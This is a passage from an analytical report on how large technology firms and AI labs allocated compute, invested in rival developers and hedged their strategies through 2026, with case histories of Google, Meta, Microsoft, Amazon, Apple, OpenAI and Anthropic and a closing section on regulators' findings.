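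People inside DeepMind mostly blamed the neglect of coding. One engineer told Nolan that in 2025 Google had been preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat, while its rivals worked on models that write software. Two of Cai's sources attributed the neglect to a shortage of compute and to disagreements among Gemini's many leaders. The shortage can't fully explain it, because DeepMind had enough compute for a serious coding effort if its leaders had agreed to make one. At the end of 2025 it probably had more than Anthropic. Much of that served Gemini's consumers, but Epoch thinks that about a million H100-equivalents went to research. Anthropic, which led in coding, had 1.19 million for everything.

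On August 5 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive to become chairman of DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, according to Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. His deputy, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations and now reports to Pichai. Hassabis had handed most of the work on Gemini to deputies soon after the project began in 2023, and Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year. The announcement therefore mostly formalized an existing division of labour, although some commentators described it as Hassabis's removal from Gemini. It is unclear whether Hassabis wanted the change. He wrote to staff that he wanted time for the big picture, but some engineers suspected a demotion.

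The reorganisation also narrowed DeepMind's research. Under Hassabis, the lab had pursued a wider range of projects than its rivals. Some of the leaders who left in August had given their staff unusual freedom to work on projects unrelated to Gemini, and Google didn't immediately say what would happen to that work. Brin had been urging key staff to commit fully to Gemini.

Dean, Vinyals and two other senior engineers left Google to start Discovery Loop, a company that aims to automate research in machine learning and other sciences. Google kept a stake in their work through Alphabet, which is a founding investor and supplies the company's compute. Investing in an outside company preserves some of the hedge without taking up the time of the lab's managers, and the start-up's other investors share the cost. But Google has no guarantee that the founders would bring a breakthrough back to it.

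Two days after the announcement, Kan and colleagues wrote that Google's chances of having the best model again had "dropped to zero". Less than eight weeks later, Google introduced Gemini 4 Argon. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gave it 53 points on an index that combines many tests, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 23 points above Google's previous large model. At first, only selected users had access to it. *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) reported that Gemini 4 Carbon, announced around the start of November, narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 4 Neon, Google's fourth model in seven weeks, followed on November 18.

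Neon scored 61 and ranked third, behind GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). It had also closed the gap in coding, scoring 59 on Artificial Analysis' test of coding agents, roughly level with Claude's best results of 58. It cost much less, at $6.86 per task compared with $12.61 for Opus 5.5 and $15.47 for Fable 5.2.

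Google had already begun training Gemini 4 by early August, so the new management deserves little of the credit for it. Shazeer and Dean may have shaped the model before they left, so the recovery is weak evidence that Google could do without them. It is better evidence that a large firm with its own chips can survive missing a generation. A specialised lab that went seven months without a new flagship might have lost its customers and then its financing.

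Google's market position is also much stronger among consumers than among businesses and programmers. Pichai and Hassabis write in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that the Gemini app has more than 950 million monthly users, which is close to ChatGPT's reach. In the second quarter of 2026, Gemini's direct revenue was running at about $12 billion a year, roughly a quarter of Anthropic's.

### Meta's open models and Llama 4

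Meta's research group began in 2013 as Facebook AI Research, or FAIR. Its founding director was Yann LeCun, who later shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. FAIR published most of its work, and in February 2023 Meta gave outside researchers a language model called Llama. From Llama 2 onwards, almost anyone could download the parameters and use them commercially for free.

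Giving away an expensive model made more sense for Meta than it would have for OpenAI. Meta earns its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so free copies of Llama cost it little revenue and took some from its rivals. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, also wanted to avoid depending on another company's closed system, the way Meta's apps depend on Apple's phones. Outside programmers found ways to run Llama more cheaply, and Meta could use their improvements.

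Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, using about twice as much compute as was used to train GPT-4. By late 2024 it had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s for the next generation of models. Epoch AI estimates that this cluster made up about 15% of Meta's AI compute.

Llama 4 came out in April 2025 and was widely seen as a disappointment. Meta had promoted the mid-sized model, Maverick, with a high ranking on a website where people vote between anonymous chatbots. It had earned that ranking with a version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower. LeCun later told the Financial Times that the team had "fudged" some results by using different versions of the model for different tests, and that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in those involved. Meta never released the largest model, Behemoth, which it had trained on 32,000 H100s.

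Meta's lab probably had at least as much compute as Anthropic when it was preparing Llama 4, and Behemoth's training run seems to have used only about a third as many chips as the new cluster held. The failure is therefore fairly good evidence that chips can't make up for weak methods or management, at least at this scale. It is less clear that Meta lacked talented people. FAIR had many, but the later Llama models came from a separate product group working to tight deadlines.

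### Meta Superintelligence Labs

Zuckerberg responded in June 2025 by announcing Meta Superintelligence Labs, led by Alexandr Wang of Scale AI, and recruiting researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic with some of the largest offers the industry had seen. He promised the lab "industry-leading levels of compute and by far the greatest compute per researcher".

Nobody outside Meta can check the second half of that promise. Epoch points out that it may refer only to the chips researchers use for experiments, and that Meta hasn't said whom it counts as a researcher. A company can also raise compute per researcher by having fewer researchers. In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the lab's FAIR, product and infrastructure teams, but spared the small group under Wang that builds the largest models. Press reports put the remaining staff at just under 3,000, so the cuts alone raised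 compute per person by about a fifth.

The cuts fell on the part of Meta that worked on alternatives to its main line of research. LeCun had argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and that machines should instead learn how the world behaves from video and other sensory data. In November 2025 he announced that he would leave to start a company based on that idea, with Meta as a partner. Meta has removed a distraction if he is wrong, but if he is right, it has given up its most valuable hedge just as it was spending the most on the approach he thinks will fail. His approach had not produced a competitor to the leading language models by then, so a manager who needed results within two years had reason to cut it.

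Meta also became less open. In April 2026 the lab released its first model, Muse Spark, and kept the parameters private. Releasing models for free had suited Meta when it was trying to hold down the price of other companies' models. It suits Meta less now that the company has paid its researchers so much for work that competitors could copy.

The reorganisation produced better models. In August 2026 Kan and colleagues rated an updated version, Muse Spark 1.2, above Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, as did Artificial Analysis. Meta had overtaken Google, one of the three leaders, little more than a year after Zuckerberg founded the lab. Google moved back ahead when it released Gemini 4 at the end of September. Artificial Analysis then placed Google among the top three labs again, with Meta outside them.

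It is impossible to tell how much of the improvement came from the new researchers, because the lab's compute roughly quadrupled during 2025 and Meta changed the managers at the same time. If chips and skilled people are complements, as one set of estimates suggests, neither would have achieved much alone. Meta could have learned more by giving the old team the new compute for six months, but no company would wait that long while rivals were releasing models every few weeks.

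Meta's assistant reaches an enormous audience through WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook, but businesses have shown less interest in its models than in Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. Although Meta spends heavily on a lab to avoid depending on other companies, its employees used Gemini so much that they were affected when Google imposed its limits, and Meta told them to use fewer tokens.

### Why recommendations keep so many of Meta's chips

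Even after this campaign, perhaps half of Meta's working AI compute runs the systems that choose which posts and ads people see. When someone opens Instagram, software picks out posts and videos that might interest them. A larger model estimates how likely the person is to watch, like or share each one, and another estimates how likely they are to respond to each ad. For many ads, Meta's expected income is the advertiser's bid multiplied by the probability of a response, so a more accurate estimate earns Meta money directly. The systems make trillions of recommendations a day, and Meta trains their models on thousands of chips.

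A rough calculation shows why these chips are hard to take away. Epoch's median estimates are that Meta had 1.72 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, with about 0.83 million of them outside the lab. Using those 0.83 million for a year would cost $9.7 billion at $1.34 an hour each, the rate Epoch assumes Meta pays for rented compute. Meta's advertising brings in over $200 billion a year, so the chips would cover that cost if they raised ad revenue by about 5%. The effect is probably much larger, since without recommendations people would see mainly posts from friends and ads chosen almost at random.

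That is an average, but a manager deciding where to put the next chip needs to know what one more chip would add. SemiAnalysis believes that making recommendation models larger still pays well. A further 1% of advertising revenue would cover the cost of about 170,000 H100-equivalents, or a sixth of what the frontier lab had.

Meta can also measure such gains within weeks by showing a new recommendation model to a small random group of users and comparing revenue. A better language model, by contrast, may take a year to build and has no obvious price once finished. Early in 2025, Meta told investors that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business. It then hired the superintelligence team and committed more to frontier research, but its advertising business has to keep growing to pay for this work.

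### How far each firm has committed

| Yardstick | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Lab's share of working AI compute, end of 2025 | 46% (32–67%) | 52% (33–81%) |
| Rivals' models and shares | Owns part of Anthropic and sells Claude | Staff used Gemini; no known stake in a leading developer |
| Research approaches | Many until August 2026, with some since moved outside | Fewer since the cuts to FAIR and LeCun's departure |
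| Planned 2026 capital spending against 2025 revenue | About 45% | About 60% |

The last row uses the spending plans both companies gave early in 2026, which for Meta were $115 billion to $135 billion. Unlike a fixed commitment, planned capital spending can be cut by cancelling next quarter's orders, but money already spent on a data centre is even harder to recover than a lease is to escape. Meta's non-cancellable contracts came to $30 billion for 2026, about 15% of a year's revenue, and fell to around $20 billion a year by the end of the decade. Anthropic's minimum payments to three cloud companies equalled nearly six years of its revenue. By this measure, neither Google nor Meta has risked nearly as much as a specialised lab.

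Google hedges more than Meta. It has customers for chips that DeepMind doesn't use, and it profits when a rival succeeds. Meta has put more of its money and its management's attention into one lab with one main approach. Its chips are less risky than they look, because many of those it bought for Muse could be used to rank videos if Muse failed. But Meta couldn't repurpose its spending on salaries that way, or any data centres it built beyond what its advertising business could use.

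These estimates also allow a crude test of pre-emption. Assistants threatened Google's search business much more directly than Meta's social networks, so if firms were mainly defending old profits, Google should have moved more of its compute into frontier research than Meta did. Epoch's median estimates show DeepMind's share of Google's chips rising from 44% to 46% during 2025, and the share used by Meta's lab rising from 45% to 52%. This looks more like two firms responding to the same news about the market. But Epoch had little direct evidence for either firm's share, especially for 2024, and much of Google's response to ChatGPT came in 2023, before the estimates begin.

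## Case histories: Microsoft, Amazon and Apple

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple all sell products that depend on other companies' frontier models. Microsoft and Amazon own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, while Apple only pays for access. All three also train their own models, but none of these was among the best in late 2026.

### Microsoft's terms with OpenAI

Microsoft committed $1 billion to OpenAI in 2019 and later raised its total commitment to $13 billion. By June 2026 it had paid $11.9 billion, according to 陆's *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (2026). In return, Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud supplier, could use OpenAI's models in its own products, and received a share of OpenAI's revenue (20%, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, 2026).

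Microsoft's licence covered OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, so Microsoft could have lost access to new models just when they became most valuable. Microsoft had also agreed not to pursue AGI independently. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, has said that the contract limited how large a model it could train.

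In the earlier example of an uncertain market, a firm could buy a stake in a rival and still enter the market later. Microsoft's stake came with restrictions on entering, which made it a worse hedge than the same shares without those restrictions.

| | Until October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's choice of cloud | Microsoft only; from January 2025, Microsoft had first refusal on new capacity | Free to buy elsewhere, but ordered another $250 billion from Microsoft | Microsoft is the "primary" supplier; OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud |
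| Microsoft's licence | Ended at AGI | Models and products to 2032, including those after AGI | To 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | 20% of revenue | 20% until a panel of experts confirmed AGI | 20% to 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed, with limits on model size if it used OpenAI's technology | No change announced |

In October 2025 OpenAI needed Microsoft's consent to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which gave Microsoft a strong bargaining position. Microsoft's stake afterwards was about 27%, according to a filing summarised in Game Industry Library (2026). The companies valued that stake at around $135 billion, about ten times what Microsoft had invested.

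The following February, OpenAI agreed to a large partnership with Amazon, which was hard to reconcile with Microsoft's remaining exclusive rights. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced terms under which it gave up those rights and stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own sales. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depend on OpenAI's technical progress, so the two companies have less reason to argue about what counts as AGI. Neither company has published the cap on these payments.

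Microsoft's accounts are a poor guide to the value of its stake in OpenAI. Its annual report, *Form 10-K* (2026), records a gain of $6.5 billion on OpenAI in the year to June 2026, after losses of $4.8 billion and $1.5 billion in the two years before. The net gain over the three years is only about $0.2 billion, because Microsoft books its share of OpenAI's losses and doesn't revalue its shares at market prices.

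The changes offer a rough test of Salant's argument that a firm with secure access to a rival's technology will spend less on its own. Microsoft began to put more effort into its own models after its access became less exclusive. But the October agreement also lifted the ban on pursuing AGI, so Microsoft might have done the same even if its access hadn't changed. Its total research and development spending rose by only 9% in the year to June 2026, half as fast as revenue. That doesn't look like the start of an all-in strategy, although the figure covers all of Microsoft's products and could hide a much larger shift towards AI.

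### How much capacity to give OpenAI

While Microsoft was OpenAI's only supplier of computing capacity, its construction plans limited how fast OpenAI could grow. OpenAI wanted more capacity than Microsoft was willing to build for a single customer, and from 2024 Microsoft let OpenAI place some orders elsewhere. Oracle won the largest, reportedly worth $300 billion.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, defended this caution in October 2025. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Q1 earnings* quotes him as saying that whenever Microsoft turns down such business, "the day after, I feel better". He didn't want all the demand to be for one kind of service, and he wanted money left for Microsoft's own research and models.

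Microsoft also keeps capacity from its other cloud customers. Its finance chief, Amy Hood, said in January 2026 that new chips go first to Microsoft's own products, such as its Copilot assistants, and to its research teams. Azure, its cloud business, gets the rest. She said Azure would have grown by more than 40% in the last quarter of 2025, instead of 39%, if it had received all the chips that came online in the previous six months.

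Demand still far exceeded supply in July 2026, so Microsoft could probably have sold more capacity if it had built it. Even so, OpenAI has become a very large customer, bringing Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, which 陆 estimates was about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue. If the 20% share applied to all of OpenAI's revenue, it made up perhaps $4 billion to $5 billion of this, and most of the rest was payment for computing.

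Bishop (2026) reports in *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* that OpenAI accounted for $10 billion of Microsoft's revenue in the following quarter, or about 11% of the total. OpenAI's own revenue was running at just over $40 billion a year that summer, so it was generating about as much revenue for Microsoft as it took in from customers. It therefore needed investors' money to pay for nearly everything else. Microsoft is exposed if investors stop providing that money, and OpenAI already owed it $6 billion at the end of June.

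Orders for future years are even more concentrated. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that its commercial backlog had grown by 84% in a year to $678 billion, but by only 25% without OpenAI. These figures imply that OpenAI accounted for at least 32% of the backlog. The total a year earlier was about $368 billion. If none of that came from OpenAI, the other customers' orders would have grown to $461 billion, leaving $217 billion for OpenAI. Any OpenAI orders in the earlier total would make its share larger.

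An analyst on the July call asked what Microsoft would do if the industry had built too much. Hood replied that about two thirds of capital spending went on chips with fairly short lead times, so Microsoft could slow its purchases. Nadella said "all of us" were reading about 1873, the year an American railway boom collapsed.

Hood's answer is persuasive for chips that Microsoft hasn't ordered yet, but less so for buildings. As of June 2026, Microsoft had signed $329.1 billion of leases that hadn't begun, mostly for data centres and for terms of up to 20 years. Some depend on conditions that may not be met, but under the rest Microsoft would owe rent even if a building stood empty.

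### Microsoft's own models and Anthropic's

Microsoft released a preview of its first large general model, MAI-1, in August 2025. It had trained the model on about 15,000 H100s, less than half as many as Meta had used for Behemoth. In November, weeks after OpenAI relaxed the restrictions, Suleyman formed a superintelligence team. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes the models that followed in June 2026 as direct competition for OpenAI.

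So far they compete mainly on cost. Microsoft says that its small coding model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on the most common tasks in Excel and is much cheaper to run. In its security product, a small model handles 90% of the tasks and a frontier model does the other 10%. Nadella said that this matches the performance of Anthropic's Mythos at half the cost. If all tasks were the same size, the small model would have to cost about 44% as much per task as the frontier model:

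$$0.9 \times 0.44 + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.5$$

Microsoft chose these comparisons, and a small model is most likely to be good enough for common tasks. Harder tasks still go to a frontier model, so routing reduces what Microsoft pays for other companies' models but doesn't end its dependence on them.

AlphaSense's *Microsoft Corp Earnings* summarises a later call on which Microsoft said it wanted its own models to lag the leading ones by only three to six months and to cost far less to train. Microsoft is better equipped for this than most followers because it can study and build on OpenAI's technology. On its April 2026 call, it described doing so to improve Copilot and lower its costs. The plan works if customers won't pay much extra for the newest model, but Anthropic's growth shows that programmers have often been willing to.

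Microsoft has also hedged by working with Anthropic. It began offering Claude in Copilot in September 2025. Two months later it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic ordered $30 billion of Azure capacity. Axios' *Microsoft tops estimates as Azure passes $100 billion annually* (2026) reports a gain of $3.2 billion on the stake in one quarter. Nadella wants Microsoft's products to keep their memory and tools separate from any one model, so that "every model is substitutable".

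The strategy had served Microsoft well financially by late 2026. Operating income rose 21% in the year to June, and more than 30 million people had paid Copilot seats, though this was a small share of the more than 450 million paid seats for its business software. For three years after ChatGPT's release, Microsoft had better access to OpenAI's models than any other large technology firm, yet in that time ChatGPT, not Copilot, became the assistant most people used.

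### Amazon's stakes, chips and models

Amazon first invested in Anthropic in 2023 and had put in $8 billion before 2026. In April 2026 it announced another $5 billion, with up to $20 billion to follow, and Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud technology over ten years, 陆 reports.

Amazon has so far gained far more from its shares in Anthropic than it is likely to earn from the cloud contract. Its profit for the second quarter of 2026 included $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly from the Anthropic stake. At an operating margin of 30%, the $100 billion contract would yield $30 billion of operating profit over a decade. The gain on the shares is unrealized, though, and could shrink as quickly as it grew. Without the other income, Amazon's net income would have been about $21 billion instead of $62.6 billion, assuming tax at 22%, but still more than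 the $18.2 billion of a year earlier.

Anthropic also helps Amazon sell its Trainium chips. New chips are hard to sell without efficient software, and Anthropic's engineers write low-level code for Trainium and advise on the design of later versions. Amazon built the Indiana campus around Trainium2. Each Trainium2 does about two thirds as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100 but reads from memory at nearly 90% of the speed. Producing answers depends on reading a model's parameters quickly, so Trainium2 is better suited to it than a comparison in H100-equivalents suggests.

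Anthropic rents computing capacity from Google, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as Amazon. Amazon also backed a second developer in February 2026, when it agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, more than it had put into Anthropic. It paid $15 billion at once, with the rest subject to conditions. OpenAI agreed to spend another $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over eight years and to use large numbers of Trainium chips.

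Amazon's own models have attracted less attention. It introduced the Nova family in December 2024, mostly as a cheaper choice for its cloud customers. That month it also opened an AGI lab in San Francisco, led by David Luan, whom it had hired from Adept. Rohit Prasad, who ran Amazon's wider AGI organisation, left at the end of 2025, and Luan left early in 2026. Amazon then put Peter DeSantis in charge of both its models and its chips. Its updated assistant, Alexa+, uses both Nova and Claude.

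Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, argues that no single model will dominate and that having its own models helps Amazon control costs. He may be right, but Amazon also has an interest in saying so, because a company that rents out chips and sells many developers' models does best when no developer dominates. If one developer pulled far ahead, Amazon would gain more from its shares in that developer than from Nova.

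### Apple: waiting or late

Apple spent about $13 billion on property and equipment in its 2025 financial year, or 3% of its revenue. It could afford far more, since it spent about seven times as much on share buybacks that year.

Apple's first plan was to run as much AI as possible on customers' devices. Its small language model has about 3 billion parameters, which would take up 6 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each. That is too much for a phone with 8 gigabytes of memory that must also run other software, so Apple compressed them to about 2 bits each, or 0.75 gigabytes. The customer pays for the chip and the electricity, and private data can stay on the phone. Harder requests go to a larger model on Apple's own servers.

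In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a version of Siri that could use a person's messages and calendar and act inside apps. It advertised these features, then postponed them in March 2025. Ruoming Pang, who led the team that built Apple's models, left for Meta that July, reportedly for a package worth over $200 million, and several colleagues followed. In December Apple announced that its head of AI, John Giannandrea, would retire.

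In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a model with 1.2 trillion parameters. Even at 2 bits per parameter, the model would take up 300 gigabytes, more than any phone could hold in memory. The companies said that Apple's AI features would continue to run on Apple's devices and private servers. Using its own hardware should make Apple less vulnerable than Meta was when Google rationed Gemini in June.

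The main argument for waiting is the price. A billion dollars is less than 1% of what Microsoft planned to invest in 2026. Apple could also choose among suppliers. It considered OpenAI and Anthropic, which reportedly asked for several billion dollars a year. Meanwhile, iPhone revenue grew 22% in the second quarter of 2026, according to Yicai, which published 陆's article.

Apple was probably late rather than waiting on purpose, since it had advertised a feature it couldn't deliver. It tried to build the assistant itself, failed, and then found that it could buy what it needed. The delay did it little harm because several developers had reached the frontier and wanted its business. If only one had, that company could have charged Apple much more or kept the model for its own devices.

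Apple could switch to another model supplier fairly easily, but building its own frontier model would be harder than its cash suggests, because it would need chips that are in short supply and researchers like the ones it lost. Its income from search is also at risk. Google paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine in Safari, far more than Apple reportedly pays for Gemini. If people ask assistants instead of searching, Apple could lose much of that income, and it would have no shares in an AI developer to offset the loss.

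### The three firms by the four yardsticks

| Yardstick | Microsoft | Amazon | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier lab's share of AI compute | Undisclosed, probably small | Undisclosed, probably small | Undisclosed; little compute in total |
| Rivals' models and shares | Uses and part-owns OpenAI and Anthropic | Uses Claude; part-owns Anthropic and OpenAI | Uses Gemini and ChatGPT; no known stake |
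| Research approaches | Mainly language models, with small ones for particular tasks | Mainly language models and agents built on them | Mainly small models for devices |
| Capital spending against 2025 revenue | About 57% | About 31% | About 3% |

The last row uses planned 2026 spending for Microsoft ($175 billion) and Amazon ($220 billion), and actual spending in the 2025 financial year for Apple. Amazon's figure looks low because most of its revenue comes from retailing; its planned spending is about 1.7 times its 2025 cloud revenue. Microsoft's figure depends on an accounting choice. In July 2026 the company began to assume that data centres last 25 years instead of 15, which moves many future leases out of its capital spending total without changing what it builds.

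Excluding debt, Microsoft had $672 billion of contractual obligations in June 2026, or about two years' revenue, compared with nearly six years' for Anthropic. Microsoft and Amazon have therefore committed heavily to data centres while hedging on whose models run in them, and Apple has avoided betting on either data centres or models.

### What a stake in a rival buys

A stake in a developer can bring a large firm cloud orders, access to models and a share of any profits. An investor that supplies the chips may also learn how much compute the developer's next model needs, how quickly customers' use is growing and which technical problems the developer can't solve. The developer could learn similar things about its supplier's chips.

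The cloud orders also lower the effective price of the shares. If Amazon invests $5 billion and Anthropic spends it all on Amazon's cloud, Amazon gets the $5 billion back as revenue. At a 30% margin, Amazon has spent $3.5 billion on computing to get $5 billion of shares. It saves this money only if it had spare capacity, because in a shortage it could have sold the same capacity to another customer for cash.

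Owning shares in a developer doesn't necessarily bring control over it. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and told Microsoft, the company's largest investor, only shortly before announcing it. Microsoft had no seat on the board. It had influence because it could offer jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him, and Altman was back within days. But that influence came mostly from Microsoft's chips and its licence to OpenAI's technology. Microsoft's shares also didn't stop OpenAI from taking its business to Amazon in 2026.

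A stake may also be too small to offset losses in the investor's main business. Suppose AI agents from OpenAI destroyed a fifth of the $83.9 billion operating profit Microsoft earned from Office, LinkedIn and its other business software in the year to June 2026. Valued at 20 times annual profit, the loss would be $336 billion. OpenAI's value would have to rise by more than $1.2 trillion for a 27% stake to make up for it. If Anthropic or Google had built the agents, the stake in OpenAI would probably lose value too. Owning shares in several developers protects against backing the wrong one, but each stake is then smaller relative to the loss.

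A firm cannot learn to build models just by owning shares in a company that does. Microsoft's licence gives it more than most investors get, but the company still had to recruit a team that could use what it received.

### What regulators found

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) used its legal powers to obtain documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In a January 2025 report, FTC staff described investments totaling more than $20 billion. The cloud companies received equity or revenue-sharing rights, some consultation and control rights, and in some cases exclusivity. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services.

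The FTC staff thought the partnerships could make it harder for other developers to get compute and engineers, make it costly for a developer to change suppliers, and give the cloud companies sensitive information that their competitors couldn't get. They didn't conclude that anyone had broken the law, and two of the five commissioners dissented from part of the report. The study described the contracts better than it measured harm. To measure harm, the FTC would have had to show, for example, that a rival developer had failed to get chips because a partner had reserved them.

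Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered only whether the investments counted as mergers it could review. Amazon's stake in Anthropic didn't qualify because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small. In March 2025, after more than a year, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019 but had not since gained control of it. That left no new merger to investigate, so the CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition.

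In 2024, the European Commission decided that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI. It then asked the companies about their exclusivity clauses, because a contract can restrict competition even if neither company controls the other.

In response to the FTC's report, Microsoft said the partnership had helped create one of the world's most successful AI start-ups and encouraged others to invest. Amazon and Anthropic told the British authority that Amazon had no board seat and that Anthropic was free to work with other cloud companies. Anthropic has since done so on a very large scale, which supports their argument. Google used the FTC's inquiry to criticise competitors that lock in their customers.

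Some of the terms that worried the FTC no longer apply. OpenAI can sell its products on any cloud, and both OpenAI and Anthropic buy compute from several suppliers. But the sums tied to cloud orders have grown. In 2026 Amazon alone offered the two labs up to $75 billion, more than three times the total in the partnerships the FTC had studied.

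## Case histories: OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI

Microsoft and Amazon would still have very profitable businesses if their bets on AI models failed, but OpenAI and Anthropic would not. SpaceXAI belongs to SpaceX, which launches rockets and sells satellite internet but now also gets a large part of its revenue from renting compute to other AI developers.

OpenAI and Anthropic had the two highest-ranked models in November 2026. Both companies' revenue grew by almost half between the second and third quarters of 2026, but OpenAI was losing far more money than Anthropic.

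| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, 2025 | $13.1 billion | $4.6 billion |
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10.0 billion | $17.0 billion |
| Adjusted operating result, third quarter | −$10.9 billion | About +$2.5 billion |
| Annual pace of revenue, October 2026 | About $50 billion | $80 billion |

OpenAI's quarterly figures come from investor documents seen by The Wall Street Journal, as reported in 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Anthropic's figures come from the company's filings, as reported by Sacra. Both companies' adjusted results exclude stock-based compensation, and Anthropic's also exclude stock it gave to match employees' donations.

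The revenue gap between OpenAI and Anthropic is partly due to accounting. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, notes that OpenAI's $50 billion revenue figure was $20 billion less than the one it had given investors a month earlier. Axios reported that the higher figure included the full value of sales through partners, which is how Anthropic counts them. Counted this way, OpenAI's revenue might have been about $70 billion a year, not far behind Anthropic's. The gap in losses would remain, because this method adds about as much to costs as to revenue.

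### OpenAI's contracts and products

OpenAI agreed to buy compute long before it had the revenue to pay for it. In November 2025 Sam Altman put its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected annualized revenue of just over $20 billion by the end of the year. The $1.4 trillion seems to have included deals that were only statements of intent, since OpenAI's later spending plans were much smaller.

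OpenAI's cloud orders with Oracle, Microsoft and Amazon come to $650 billion, or 13 years of revenue at October's pace. It has not published a prospectus like Anthropic's, so outsiders can't tell how much of that it would owe if it didn't use the capacity.

OpenAI spent about $34 billion in 2025, according to Zitron's account of its audited figures, and lost roughly $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. In the third quarter of 2026 it lost $1.09 per dollar before stock pay, down from $1.50 in the second, 金融界 reports. Including that quarter's $2.6 billion of stock pay, the loss was $1.35 per dollar, which is the better comparison with 2025. OpenAI's losses are shrinking relative to its revenue, but it lost more than half as much in that quarter as in all of 2025.

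Investors have to cover most of the difference. Amazon's $50 billion investment, much of it conditional, would cover about 14 months of operating losses, excluding stock compensation, at the third-quarter rate. This is a rough guide, because an operating loss can differ considerably from the cash a company uses.

Until recently OpenAI spread its compute over many products. Besides ChatGPT and its programming tools, it ran Sora, which it has since closed. In 2025 it also agreed to pay about $6.5 billion for a device start-up founded by the designer Jony Ive. When Gemini 3 overtook OpenAI's models that November, Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT and postponed work on advertising and on agents for shopping and health.

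OpenAI didn't postpone advertising for long. ChatGPT began showing advertisements in February 2026, and by August they were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, Landymore reports. That was only about 2% of OpenAI's revenue in October. Sales to business customers doubled in the third quarter and now make up more than half of the total, according to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. If he meant that they doubled from the second quarter, they accounted for at least 75% of the company's growth. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to newer models as well as business products.

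ChatGPT, the programming tools and the business products all depend on language models, so having several products protects OpenAI against a change in what customers want but not against a dead end in language model research. Video generation was a little different as a research approach, since some researchers expect machines to learn how the physical world works from video. OpenAI probably moved closer to an all-in strategy when it closed Sora, although it may have kept some of the video research.

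### Anthropic's narrower business

Anthropic has concentrated on programming and business customers. Kahn reports that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. By September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, and about 250 had each brought in more than $10 million. Rijo also gives a net revenue retention of about 900%, which means existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier.

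Customers who can increase their use ninefold in a year can also reduce it quickly. In June, they had contracted to buy only about $10.8 billion of future service, less than one quarter's revenue at the second-quarter pace. Anthropic has been offering lower prices to businesses that sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to disappointment with several versions of Opus and to the strength of OpenAI's Astra. Programmers can switch models easily, so a few months with a weaker model can cost an AI developer a lot of revenue.

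Anthropic's accounts also show a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but this is a poor measure of the business's performance. The company had sold investors notes that convert into shares, and accounting rules required it to record a loss on the notes as the shares rose in value. Its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of the year.

In November Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its initial public offering, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed their first day just above $97, up 17% from the IPO price, while American share indexes were at seven-month lows (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Investors were willing to finance an all-in strategy that autumn, even in a falling market.

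### How much compute Anthropic has promised to buy

Published totals for Anthropic's compute commitments range from $518 billion to more than $900 billion. They differ mainly because Anthropic kept signing contracts and because some totals leave out leases.

| Total | Date of filing | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | September draft | Spending on AI infrastructure over ten years |
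| $542–567 billion | 26 October | $417 billion of commitments, plus $125–150 billion for capacity starting in 2028 to 2031 |
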